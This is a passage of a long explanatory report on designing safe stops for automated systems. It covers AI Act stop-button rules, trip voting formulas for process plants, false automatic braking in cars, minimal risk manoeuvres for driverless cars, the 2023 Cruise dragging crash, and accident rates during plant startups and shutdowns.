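Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, comes close to addressing this subject. It requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state" (consolidated text, European Commission's *Article 14* page).

This duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and lists late technical standards among the reasons compliance was harder than expected. The start date for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include some uses in critical infrastructure, but not every AI system in those sectors counts as high-risk, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes. For AI in the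 regulated products covered by Annex I, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to driverless cars. Under the European Commission's *Article 109*, the Commission only has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain later vehicle rules. The 2026 amendments also moved machinery to the part of Annex I that leaves most requirements to sector-specific law, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

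As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to keep the ability to return it to human control within a reasonable time, consider the disruption that a full shutdown might cause, and test a plan for continuing without the AI. Legislators removed all three duties before the governor signed the act on 16 April 2025. The surviving section, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which the operator develops "after deploying the system".

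A federal bill would revive part of the idea for the largest AI systems. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require the regulator to consider whether a shutdown measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and to consider moving dependent operations to a backup.

Article 14 does not define a safe state, and its stop-button clause covers only stops that a person orders. Its aim of reducing risks to health and safety is broad enough to include people outside the system, but the article does not require designers to identify them. Montana's section does not mention stopping. Neither text specifies how long a system may stay stopped, who must clear it, or whether anyone must analyse, before deployment, the harm a stop could do.

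## Setting the trigger: false stops against missed stops

Once designers know how much harm a stop can do in each situation, they have to decide how readily the system should stop. Process engineers can estimate the rates of both false stops and missed stops from how often their sensors and valves fail in ways that trigger an unneeded stop or prevent a needed one.

### How a process plant trips

A chemical plant or oil platform usually has two separate layers of automation. The ordinary control system keeps pressures, temperatures and levels near their targets, and a *safety instrumented system* trips the process when that control fails. The safety system has its own sensors, logic solver (the computer or relay circuit that decides whether to trip) and final elements, usually valves. The two are separate because a faulty controller may be the reason the pressure is rising. IEC 61511, the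 process-industry version of IEC 61508, covers these safety systems.

Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a pipeline with four pressure transmitters, one logic solver and two shutdown valves. The logic solver trips the line when any two transmitters read too high, which engineers call two-out-of-four voting. The valves sit one behind the other, so closing either one stops the flow, which is one-out-of-two voting. A false trip in the sensors, the logic or the valves stops the flow, so the system's false-trip rate is the sum of the rates for these three stages.

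### What causes a false trip

One faulty part does not always stop a plant. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) distinguishes the false activation of a single element, a false trip of the safety function and a false shutdown of the process. If a trip needs two sensors to agree, one faulty sensor causes only a false activation, and a technician can repair the sensor while the plant runs.

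Their formulas add up three sources of false trips:

- **Internal failures.** An element acts without cause, as when a valve closes because its actuator has lost air.
- **False demands.** The equipment works but responds to something harmless, such as sunlight or a welder's flame.
- **Detected dangerous failures.** Self-tests find that too few channels still work, and the system shuts the plant down because it can no longer protect it.

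The last source of false trips is a system that deliberately shuts down when it detects a failed channel, accepting a certain false trip to avoid a possible missed one. This matters most when every channel has to agree, because one dead channel is then enough to block a trip. But shutting down for every such failure gives up some of the protection against false trips that the voting was supposed to provide.

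IEC 61511 requires designers to estimate the false-trip rate and consider it when choosing a design, but Lundteigen and Rausand note that the standard does not explain how to do this.

### The voting formulas

The formulas below cover one stage of a safety system, such as its sensors. They use five quantities:

- λDU is the rate at which one channel develops a dangerous failure that nobody notices. The example uses 1 in a million hours.
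- λSO is the rate at which one channel fails by calling for a trip without cause. The example uses 5 in a million hours.
- τ is the time between tests that would reveal a hidden failure, here one year or 8,760 hours.
- r is the average time needed to repair a channel after a false signal, here 24 hours.
- β is the share of failures that affect every channel at once, here 5 per cent for both kinds of failure.

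The *probability of failure on demand* is the average chance that the system will not respond when danger arises.

| Voting | Probability of failure on demand | False trips per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-one | λDU τ/2 | λSO |
| One-out-of-two | [(1−β)λDU τ]²/3 + βλDU τ/2 | (2−β)λSO |
| Two-out-of-two | (2−β)λDU τ/2 | 2[(1−β)λSO]² r + βλSO |
| Two-out-of-three | [(1−β)λDU τ]² + βλDU τ/2 | 6[(1−β)λSO]² r + βλSO |

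A hidden failure can begin at any time between two tests, so it lasts half the interval on average, which explains the τ/2 for a single channel. With one-out-of-two voting, the system misses a danger only if both channels have failed. The squared term is the chance that they failed independently, and the β term is the chance that one cause disabled both.

The false-trip formulas follow the same logic. A two-out-of-three system can trip falsely in six ways, because any of the three channels can give the first false signal and either of the other two can give a second before technicians repair the first.

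### Comparing the four arrangements

The example inputs give these results:

| Voting | Chance of missing a danger | Average time between false trips |
|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-one | 0.0044, or 1 in 228 | 23 years |
| One-out-of-two | 0.00024, or 1 in 4,130 | 12 years |
| Two-out-of-two | 0.0085, or 1 in 117 | 455 years |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.00029, or 1 in 3,470 | 451 years |

Compared with a single channel, two channels that can each trip the plant alone almost double the false trips but make missed trips 18 times rarer. If both channels must agree before the plant trips, false trips become 20 times rarer, but missed trips almost double. Two-out-of-three voting makes both errors rarer than they are with a single channel, because one faulty channel can neither trip the plant by itself nor block a necessary trip.

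Common-cause failures limit the improvement. They account for three-quarters of the two-out-of-three system's missed trips and almost 99 per cent of its false trips. A shared cause will still disable all the channels about once in 4,570 demands, and trip them all about once in 457 years, however many identical channels a designer adds. Lowering those rates requires a smaller β, which might mean buying sensors from different makers or giving the valves separate air supplies.

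The choice also depends on how much worse a missed trip is than a false one. If a dangerous pressure arises once in ten years, replacing a single channel with two-out-of-two voting avoids about 100 false trips for every extra missed one. That is a bad exchange if a missed trip could burst a vessel and a false one only halts production, but it may be worthwhile if a false trip would cut off a hospital's power.

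A plant with 100 single-channel functions, each tripping falsely once every 23 years on average, would have more than four false trips a year. Improving only one stage of a function may not reduce false trips much. If two-out-of-three sensors feed a one-out-of-two pair of valves with the same failure rates, the system still trips falsely about once in 11 years, almost always because of the valves.

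The results for the voted systems cover only internal failures, not false demands, which voting may not prevent. If a welder's torch triggers all three flame detectors once in ten years, two-out-of-three voting does not prevent those trips. The results are also less precise than they look because the formulas vary between methods. Lundteigen and Rausand compare their formulas with the PDS method, which doubles the common-cause term for two-out-of-three voting and would therefore give a false trip about every 228 years. Jigar and colleagues report weaknesses in the earlier formulas and propose replacements.

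Using a single value of β for both missed and false trips is another simplification. A jammed actuator can keep a valve from closing but can't make it close too early, so the two kinds of failure may have different shared causes. For this reason, Lundteigen and Rausand warn that the IEC 61508 checklist for estimating β may be unsuitable for false trips.

### When operators bypass a trip

Lost production is usually the most visible effect of a false trip, but each one also adds a shutdown and a restart, which bring other dangers. Operators who no longer trust a trip may bypass it, for example by fitting a wire across a contact or forcing a signal to "normal" in software. Lundteigen and Rausand give no figures for how often false trips lead to a bypass.

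Even so, the effect of a bypass can be calculated. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, explain that the probability of failure on demand is also the average share of time when the safety function cannot work. Time in bypass therefore adds directly to it. One eight-hour bypass a year adds 8 ÷ 8,760, or 0.0009. For the two-out-of-three system in the example, this would make a missed trip about four times as likely.

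The same calculation changes the comparison between one-out-of-two and two-out-of-three voting. Before bypasses are counted, one-out-of-two misses slightly fewer dangers but has 38 times as many false trips. If those false trips lead operators to bypass it for just 25 extra minutes a year, it no longer misses fewer dangers. A designer who expects operators to lose patience with a trip should include the likely bypass time in the estimate.

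### Why most stops can be false

A pressure trip compares one measurement with one limit. A driverless car instead uses a model trained on examples to recognise people, vehicles and obstacles. The model scores how likely it is that something dangerous lies ahead, and the designer chooses the score at which the car stops. Lowering that threshold catches more dangers but causes more false stops, as lowering a pressure limit would.

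Real danger is rare, though, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false stops. The share of stops that are justified is

P = sb / [sb + f(1 − b)]

where b is the share of scenes that contain a real danger, s is the share of those dangers that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless scenes in which it stops the car anyway.

Suppose that a fleet passes through 10 million scenes, 100 of which contain a real danger. All the figures here are invented.

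| Threshold | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False stops | Share of stops justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Medium | 95 | 5 | 1,000 | 9% |
| High | 80 | 20 | 100 | 44% |

At the low threshold, the detector is right in 99 per cent of dangerous scenes and 99.9 per cent of harmless ones, but 99 of every 100 stops are false. A driver or police officer who sees only the stops will conclude that the detector is useless, even though it catches all but one of the dangers.

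A high share of false stops therefore doesn't prove that the threshold is wrong. If a missed danger does 500 times as much harm as a false stop, the medium threshold is the best of the three, even though more than 90 per cent of its stops are false. Its total harm equals that of 3,500 false stops, compared with 10,500 at the low threshold and 10,100 at the high one. If a missed danger is 5,000 times as harmful, the low threshold is best.

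That ratio depends on where the car stops, so a single threshold for every road will be too high in some places and too low in others.

### Unneeded automatic braking in cars

*Automatic emergency braking* applies a car's brakes when a collision seems imminent and the driver has not braked hard enough. A false activation can cause a rear-end crash.

One of the largest American investigations by complaint count is into Honda's automatic emergency braking. It began in February 2022 with 278 complaints and covered an estimated 1.73 million cars, according to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022). When the agency moved the case to a more detailed stage in 2024, it had 1,294 complaints about CR-V and Accord models, including 31 that alleged a crash and 50 that alleged an injury. After adding Honda's reports and removing duplicates, NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents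 that might be related. By then the investigation covered 2.99 million vehicles, according to Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles*.

Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limits. Many owners said dealers either could not reproduce the braking or called it normal. Both accounts are consistent with a detector that works as designed but whose threshold drivers find too sensitive. A separate investigation into the Honda Insight and Passport had 475 reports, and the complaints sent directly to NHTSA included three crashes and eight injuries.

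A related problem, Tesla's "phantom braking", affected cars using adaptive cruise control or the company's more advanced driver assistance. NHTSA treated it as distinct from emergency braking. Cars typically lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds on fast roads with nothing ahead. The agency received 1,182 complaints across 695,000 cars but identified no crashes, according to its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). It closed the case on 29 June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but said that closing it did not rule out a defect.

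Drivers in the Tesla cases usually cancelled the braking by pressing the accelerator, and the cars stayed in their lanes without stopping completely. Drivers of heavy trucks may find it harder to recover. An investigation into Freightliner trucks began in 2023 with 18 complaints, some about trucks that stopped completely in a travel lane, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*.

Complaint counts are a poor way to compare manufacturers, because they partly reflect where owners chose to complain. Complaints made to NHTSA were only about 5 per cent of the 25,900 Tesla reports it eventually counted. For the CR-V and Accord, the agency had 1,294 complaints, while Honda knew of 1,991 reports. The counts also don't show how many false activations occurred per mile or how many crashes the same brakes prevented.

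### What the US braking standard tests

In the United States, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* sets requirements for both false stops and missed stops. It requires a car to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle from speeds up to 80 km/h without help from the driver, and up to 100 km/h when the driver also brakes. It also sets tests with slower vehicles, braking vehicles and pedestrians.

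Two tests check for false activation, both at 80 km/h in daylight. In one, the car drives towards a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks, lying flat on the road. In the other, it drives between two parked vehicles 4.5 metres apart. The system fails if it adds 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A weaker false activation passes, so the tests limit the harm from a false stop without requiring the system to avoid every one.

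These tests omit many of the conditions that drivers complain about. Tesla owners often described shadows on sunny roads, and Land Line reports that truck drivers blamed shadows from overpasses and guardrails on bends. The standard's tests use a straight, dry course with no overhead structures, and they exclude driving towards a low sun. A car could therefore pass both tests and still brake falsely at many bridges. A few successful runs also cannot establish a low error rate. A tester would need about 3,000 passes without an error to be 95 per cent confident that a car brakes falsely on fewer than one pass in 1,000.

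High speeds make the trade-off harder. A car that can slow at 8 m/s² must start braking 0.7 seconds before impact at 40 km/h, but 1.4 seconds before impact at 80 km/h. The driver might still steer away during that extra time, so a system that brakes early enough to avoid every collision will also brake in some cases that would have ended safely.

The standard also bars manufacturers from giving ordinary drivers a switch that disables the system, with exceptions for police vehicles, towing and some off-road driving. The system normally has to return to its default mode each time the driver starts the car. Drivers therefore can't easily turn off a system that annoys them, which makes the limit on false activations more important.

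NHTSA issued FMVSS 127 in May 2024 and estimated that it would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, challenged the rule in court in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the next month at the government's request (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

In 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* describes the delay as already decided, but the 2029 date stands until the agency adopts a final rule. The proposal would also clarify the permitted test speeds and add a way to check that the system detects its own malfunctions.

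The industry group argues that the current standard would make cars brake unpredictably and frustrate their drivers, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. The group's members have a financial interest in a weaker rule, and the report gives no false-activation rates. The claim is still plausible, because a manufacturer that struggles to meet the collision tests can lower its braking threshold and still pass the two tests for false activation.

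### When voting stops helping

Identical copies of a detection model that receive the same camera image will give the same answer, whether it is right or wrong, so running three copies and requiring two to agree does not correct the model's mistakes. In the voting formulas, β is then 1, and every arrangement has the same two error rates as a single channel. Three copies can protect against a broken computer, but if the model mistakes a shadow for a wall, all three will make the same mistake.

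The other assumptions in the formulas fail too. The formulas treat failures as random in time, but a model's errors depend on its input. If a bridge causes a false stop today, it may cause another tomorrow and stop every other car that runs the same software. A 24-hour repair time has little relevance when the fix is to retrain the model, and an annual test reveals errors only in the situations it includes.

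Different types of sensors are less likely to make the same mistake. A shadow can mislead a camera but has no effect on radar, while a steel plate can produce a strong radar echo but look flat to a camera. Requiring both sensors to detect an obstacle before the car braked would prevent many false stops. But as with other two-out-of-two voting, the car would not brake if either sensor missed a real obstacle.

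Tesla's case offers some evidence that the choice of sensors affects unexpected braking. The company switched from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, and complaints began to rise that November. NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data aligned with the change. Publicity also affected the number of complaints, so their timing alone can't establish the cause. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the unexpected braking, and by 2025 the agency recorded only 19 incidents in a year. The agency did not report in its summary whether the updates also made the cars slower to react to real obstacles.

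Designers can measure how often two detectors err together by running both on the same recorded drives. Suppose each gives a false alarm in one scene per 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would give a false alarm in one scene per million. If the recordings show both doing so in one scene per 2,000, half of each detector's false alarms are shared, and requiring both to agree before the vehicle stops will only halve the false stops. Designers need to count shared misses separately, in scenes with real dangers, because two detectors can have different false alarms but miss the same pedestrian.

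## Choosing where and how a vehicle comes to rest

Once something triggers a stop, a driverless car has to either leave moving traffic or come to rest in it, so its designers must decide beforehand which stopping places it will try to reach, and in what order.

### What the definitions leave open

The SAE definition of a minimal risk condition does not specify where the vehicle must stop or limit the remaining risk, so a car stopped on the hard shoulder and one stopped in the middle lane of a motorway can both meet it. The British glossary entry *Minimal risk condition* (BSI, 2023) widens the purpose from reducing the risk of a crash to reducing the risk of "a collision or other loss", which could include harm to a patient in a delayed ambulance.

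ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) is the first part of an international standard on minimal risk manoeuvres. The aim is to stop the car in the safest achievable way, which may not be the quickest, and the car may break traffic rules to do it. The standard divides the manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. This part sets requirements and tests for the two simplest kinds, the straight stop and the in-lane stop, both of which end in a traffic lane.

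A temporary halt that the car can handle within its operational design domain does not count as a minimal risk manoeuvre. Once a minimal risk manoeuvre begins, the car cannot return to normal driving automatically, so a false trigger leaves it stopped until a person intervenes.

If a failure disables the automated driving system completely, a separate, cruder vehicle function has to bring the car to a controlled stop in its path. SAE and ISO call this a *failure mitigation strategy*. Brettin and colleagues argue that braking without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if the car happens to stop somewhere safe.

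### The order of preference

The best place to stop is usually the one furthest from moving traffic, but a damaged car generally has to do more to reach a better place.

| Option | What the car needs | What can rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the trip | Nearly full driving ability and power for the whole journey | A fault in steering, braking or sensing; weather the car can't handle |
| Limp to an exit, car park or depot | A view all round, propulsion, steering and several minutes of power | Failing power; traffic much faster than the car |
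| Stop on the shoulder | A clear view of every lane it must cross, steering and some seconds of movement | A broken driveshaft, lost side sensors, no shoulder |
| Stop at the kerb | A view of parked cars and cyclists, and precise low-speed steering | No free space; a fire station entrance or bus stop |
| Stop in its own lane | Brakes and enough steering to stay in the lane | A level crossing, tram track or junction, if the car can still roll clear |

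A car travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 4 m/s² stops in its lane in about 7 seconds and 96 metres. Driving on to an exit 2 km away at 40 km/h takes three minutes, and the sensors, steering and power must keep working for all of it. During that time, vehicles coming from behind at 100 km/h approach the car at a relative speed of 60 km/h, so driving on is only worthwhile if the exit is much safer than the nearest shoulder.

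ISO defines the shoulder as a place for broken-down vehicles and also as a way for emergency vehicles to bypass congestion. A car that pulls onto it in a traffic jam may block the only route an ambulance has left. A ranking based on crashes will not include this drawback.

Cruise ranked its fallbacks by how much driving ability remained. Its scale of five *degraded states* appears in an engineering report that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC:

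1. The car has a harmless fault and works until the end of its shift.
2. It has a tolerable fault in a safety system, finishes the current trip under stricter limits and returns to the depot.
3. Its performance has suffered enough to threaten safe driving, so it pulls over to a safe place at the roadside.
4. It has lost part of its main driving system, and a secondary system slows it gradually while steering it clear of high-risk areas such as junctions.
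5. It has lost the main driving system completely and stops quickly in its lane.

The scale gives engineers a clear rule for each fault, but the outcome also depends on the road. At level 5, a car stops in its lane whether it is on a quiet street or blocking the only way out of a fire station. A designer can combine the scale with the hazard analysis's ranking of situations, for example by routing cars that are returning home with a level 2 fault away from tram tracks.

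### When the least bad option is unacceptable

A minimal risk condition is minimal only relative to the alternatives available at that moment, so the least dangerous stopping place qualifies even if every alternative is dangerous. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a proposal to address this by splitting the term in two. The *attainable* minimal risk condition is the best state the car can reach with whatever still works. The *expected* one is the best state that a fully working automated driving system could reach in the same vehicle on the same road.

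The proposal gives three examples of a car that stops in an active lane. In the first, the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, and in the second, a blizzard makes the road impassable. No driving system could have reached the shoulder in either case, so the lane stop is the attainable and expected condition. In the third, a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, and the car can no longer detect whether its path to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, but the driving system has failed to meet the expected condition because the vehicle could still move and the shoulder was there.

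Without this distinction, a car so poorly designed that it can only stop in its lane would always achieve its minimal risk condition, and its maker could describe it as Level 4, the SAE level at which the system needs no human fallback. Under the proposal, the car would instead be expected to stop outside the active lane unless the road, or a part of the vehicle other than its driving system, prevents it. But it is difficult to decide which parts belong to the driving system. A brake actuator, for instance, might count as part of that system or as part of the rest of the vehicle.

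Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, argue for a hierarchy of stopping conditions to suit different kinds of degradation. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, summarise their test of whether a condition is acceptable. It considers how often the car performs the manoeuvre, how risky the resulting position is, and how quickly someone resolves it. Multiplying the three gives a rough estimate:

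R = f × h × T

where R is the risk that these stops add per hour of driving, f is the number of manoeuvres per hour of driving, h is the chance of serious harm per hour at a standstill, and T is the average number of hours until the stop is resolved. The figures below are invented.

| Position | Manoeuvres | Risk while stopped | Time to resolve | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway shoulder | 1 per 1,000 hours | 1 in 100,000 per hour | 2 hours | 1 in 50 million per driving hour |
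| Motorway lane | 1 per million hours | 1 in 100 per hour | 30 minutes | 1 in 200 million per driving hour |

An hour stopped in the lane is 1,000 times as dangerous as an hour stopped on the shoulder, but the lane stops are so rare that they add only a quarter as much risk as the shoulder stops. If the lane stops became ten times as common, they would add more risk than the shoulder stops.

The average risk can also be acceptable when some individual stops are unacceptably dangerous. In this example, each lane stop has a 1 in 200 chance of causing serious harm, and each shoulder stop has a 1 in 50,000 chance. A designer therefore needs to limit the risk of each stop as well as the risk across the fleet. The three factors also leave out the danger of the manoeuvre itself, which was decisive in the worst crash in Cruise's history.

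### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash. Exponent examined the car's recorded data, inspected the evidence at Cruise over several days and interviewed employees. It had too little time to evaluate every relevant part of the software, and the published version of its report has many redactions, but the main sequence of events is clear.

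A Nissan with a human driver and a Cruise robotaxi set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian crossing against the signal had walked through the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The times below are in seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
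| −0.25 | The robotaxi, travelling at 19.1 mph, begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | It comes to a first, brief stop |
| +3.8 | It is moving again, and its traction control reacts to the resistance of her body |
| +5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation puts it into a degraded state, which triggers an immediate stop |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

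Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact either. To miss the pedestrian completely, the robotaxi would have had to command braking by the moment she landed in its lane. But Exponent found that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

The robotaxi drove on because of two mistakes. Its software had lost track of the pedestrian's true position and wrongly concluded that the car had been in a side collision, so it chose to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map led the software to reject the spot. Avoiding either mistake should have kept the car where it was.

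Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software detected her legs briefly but neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped dragging her because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which it treated as a vehicle fault.

California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and the company paused its driverless fleet two days later. In its recall notice to NHTSA, which covered the software in 950 vehicles, Cruise described the defect as the car trying to pull over when it should have stayed still. According to NHTSA, this could happen after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. The design change therefore concerned whether the car should move or stay still after a collision.

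Pulling over is normally better than stopping in the lane. After a collision, though, the system must confirm that nobody is underneath or against the car before moving it, and the impact may have put a person where the sensors have the poorest coverage. Staying put requires less information, so it is the better default whenever the car may have touched someone.

Holding still after a collision can't be an absolute rule. The Waymo in Scottsdale, for example, stayed on the teenager's foot. There is also a strong reason to move a car off a level crossing when a train is approaching, even after an impact. After any possible contact with a person, the car should hold still and connect at once to someone who can question the people at the scene, check every camera view and decide whether to move it.

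### Getting out of a standstill

Kröger and Brettin start with a private car that has already stopped, the point where most work on these manoeuvres ends. They list nearly 30 reasons for the stop in three groups: failures while driving within the design domain, reaching the limits of that domain, and events the designers did not expect or consider. The first group includes a hardware fault, a dropped radio link, flash ice, worn road markings and a passenger who grabs the controls.

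The reason for a stop determines what the car can still do. A car with no faults that stopped for a rain shower may be able to continue once the rain passes, but a car with a failed power supply may not be able to complete another lane change. The remote worker who decides what the car does next needs to know the reason, yet depends mainly on data from the car that has just failed.

Kröger and Brettin drew *scenario trees* for five of the reasons. Each tree starts from one cause, such as the loss of internal power, and branches at yes-or-no questions until it reaches an end state. Groups of up to eight knowledgeable people developed the trees in two brainstorming sessions. In most cases, the car could start the manoeuvre safely and reach a standstill. In some, it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or outside its design limits. Many branches ended with a temporary return to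 traffic, sometimes with a partly defective driving system.

The trees have no probabilities, so they can show an operator's possible choices but not which are common or safest. The choices also depend on the road:

- In a motorway lane, the operator has a strong reason to get the car moving or onto the shoulder. But the link could drop halfway, a damaged car could swerve into a faster lane, and drivers who expect it to stay still could be caught out.
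- On a motorway shoulder, even a fully recovered car may be safer staying put than rejoining fast traffic from a standstill.
- In a town lane, the operator should still try to clear the lane, although the lower speed difference makes a crash less likely.
- At the side of a town road, there is usually time to send someone.

Kröger and Brettin rate stops on urban roads as less critical because they focus on crashes. The blocked fire engines in San Francisco are a reason not to apply that rating to a robotaxi fleet, since traffic on a narrow street may be slow but have no room to pass a stopped car. Kröger and Brettin acknowledge that fleets raise further problems, such as a shoulder too small for several stopped cars.

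Sometimes leaving the car where it is and moving it are both unacceptably dangerous. Better operator training cannot solve this problem, because the earlier decision to drive there created it.

### What the rules require

On regulation, Kröger and Brettin mainly find that the rules require a car to reach a standstill but include little on how it should leave one. The details differ by jurisdiction.

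EU Regulation 2022/1426 defines a minimal risk manoeuvre as one that minimises risk in traffic by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition. This assumes that a minimal risk condition is safe, which Kröger and Brettin reject, as do Brettin and colleagues. A fully automated vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause has gone. The manufacturer must include the takeover procedure in the operating manual. The rules give no procedure for a car whose fault persists, or for one that can drive but has lost its backup power.

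Germany's Road Traffic Act requires a car with an autonomous driving function to put itself into a risk-minimising state when it reaches a system limit, suffers a fault that impairs driving, or comes to the edge of its approved operating area. A remote supervisor must then assess the situation. The supervisor checks the manoeuvres the car proposes for returning to traffic, and can suggest another if the car requests one. Brettin and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether a car that meets unfamiliar roadworks may continue with remote help, because it may be at one of the limits where the law requires it to minimise risk. A separate German ordinance of July 2025 allows remotely driven vehicles and requires them to have a minimal risk manoeuvre, but does not specify its design in detail.

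According to draft guidance for the UN regulation on automated driving, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the requirements establish when a vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition, but not how it must do so or what its end state must be. The expected end state is a full stop with the parking brake applied and possibly the hazard lights on. Manufacturers can therefore suit the manoeuvre to the situation, but a vehicle stopped this way can still be in a bad location.

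**United States.** Federal policy relies on manufacturers' voluntary safety self-assessments instead of the type approval used in Europe. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed federal requirements for leaving a standstill. California, however, requires driverless cars to have the fallback.

ISO's standard always requires human interaction before a car resumes operation, whereas the EU regulation can be read to let a car resume after only its own checks. Human confirmation guards against errors in a car's assessment of its own condition, such as the Cruise robotaxi made, but it also prolongs harmless stops, especially if many cars need confirmation at once.

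### Driving only where the vehicle can stop

Brettin and colleagues propose limiting a remotely operated vehicle to conditions in which it can stop adequately without the radio link. These conditions form a separate operational design domain for remote operation. A dedicated on-board system could perform the stopping manoeuvre, although ISO treats it as a function of the automated driving system.

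One example is a vehicle whose automated system can handle a motorway with an 80 km/h limit in dry weather. In rain, a remote driver takes over, and a dedicated onboard system can still stop the vehicle if the link to the remote driver fails. Nothing on board can handle snow, so an authority might permit the service in summer but refuse it in winter.

With this approach, safety no longer depends on a perfect mobile connection, which no operator can guarantee. However, the service area is smaller, because remote driving can no longer take the vehicle everywhere its automation cannot go. Brettin and colleagues also concede that a system able to stop safely in these conditions is Level 4 automation, although companies often turn to remote driving because Level 4 is difficult to build. They illustrate the idea with this example but have not tested it on the road, and one of the team works for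 Vay, a remote-driving company.

Kröger and Brettin similarly suggest that automated cars in general should stay out of any area where a minimal risk manoeuvre would leave them in an unacceptable position, even if they can drive there. The two papers share an author, so their agreement is not independent support, but the principle follows directly from the operator's dilemma. For a long bridge with no shoulder, it would mean keeping the cars off or equipping them to reach the far end after any likely fault.

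## Shutting down and restarting a process plant

A driverless car stops within seconds or minutes, but a large refinery unit takes hours to shut down and more hours to restart. In the meantime its vessels may hold hot, pressurised or flammable material, so operators have to control the unit throughout the shutdown, while it is idle and during the restart.

### Why the way down and the way up are dangerous

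Engineers design a continuous plant mainly to run steadily. Heaters supply about as much heat as coolers remove, pressure pushes each fluid in the intended direction, and automatic controllers correct small disturbances. During a shutdown or startup, temperatures and pressures leave their normal range, and if one vessel loses pressure before its neighbour does, the flow between them can reverse.

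People also do more of the work during a restart. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB, 2005) warned that when refineries and chemical plants restart, many jobs happen at once and operators run many automatic systems by hand. They may also have to bypass some trips. For example, a trip that stops a pump when the flow is too low would stop it at every attempted start, because the flow begins at zero. If nobody restores the trip afterwards, the plant runs without that protection.

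The crew restarting a plant may be tired after a long shutdown and under pressure to resume production, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' newsletter *Process Safety Beacon* (2005). Some continuous plants start up so rarely that the staff have little experience of doing so. Better reliability makes this worse, because operators get less practice at stopping and starting a plant that seldom stops.

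### How many accidents happen in these periods

The best-known figure comes from *Tame Your Transient Operations*, a 2010 article in *Chemical Processing* by two ExxonMobil Chemical engineers, Scott Ostrowski and Kelly Keim. They estimate that refineries and petrochemical plants spend less than 10 per cent of their time in *transient operations*, such as startups and shutdowns, but that at least half of their process safety incidents happen during them. If half of the incidents fall in a tenth of the time, an hour of transient operation produces nine times as many as an hour of normal running.

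The 50 per cent figure is based on old data. Ostrowski and Keim cite a 1998 analysis, which covered 500 incidents collected in 1996, according to LNS Research's *Why 10% of Your Operations Cause 50% of Your Safety Incidents*. A later CSB digest of startup and shutdown accidents attributed the figure to "a 2010 study", which makes the data look newer than they are. The definition of transient operations is also very broad. It includes runaway reactions, emergency responses and leaks of hazardous material, so some incidents count as transient simply because something had already gone wrong.

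Other figures differ from this one. The CSB digest also quotes the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, which says that incidents occur five times more often during startup than in normal operation. That estimate is based on a 1992 survey of large property losses. If it means five times as many incidents per hour, startups that took up a tenth of the time would account for about 36 per cent of incidents. A conference paper, *Eliminating Difficult Start Ups with State Based Controls* (2012), puts the share for startups and shutdowns at 70 per cent. AIChE reports that only 3 of the 38 major incidents CSB had investigated since 1998 happened during the startup of continuous equipment, although those three killed 22 people. That count excludes batch processes and shutdowns.

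The sources support the claim that the risk per hour is several times higher during startups and shutdowns than in normal running, but they are too weak to establish that startups and shutdowns alone cause half of all incidents.

### Texas City, 2005

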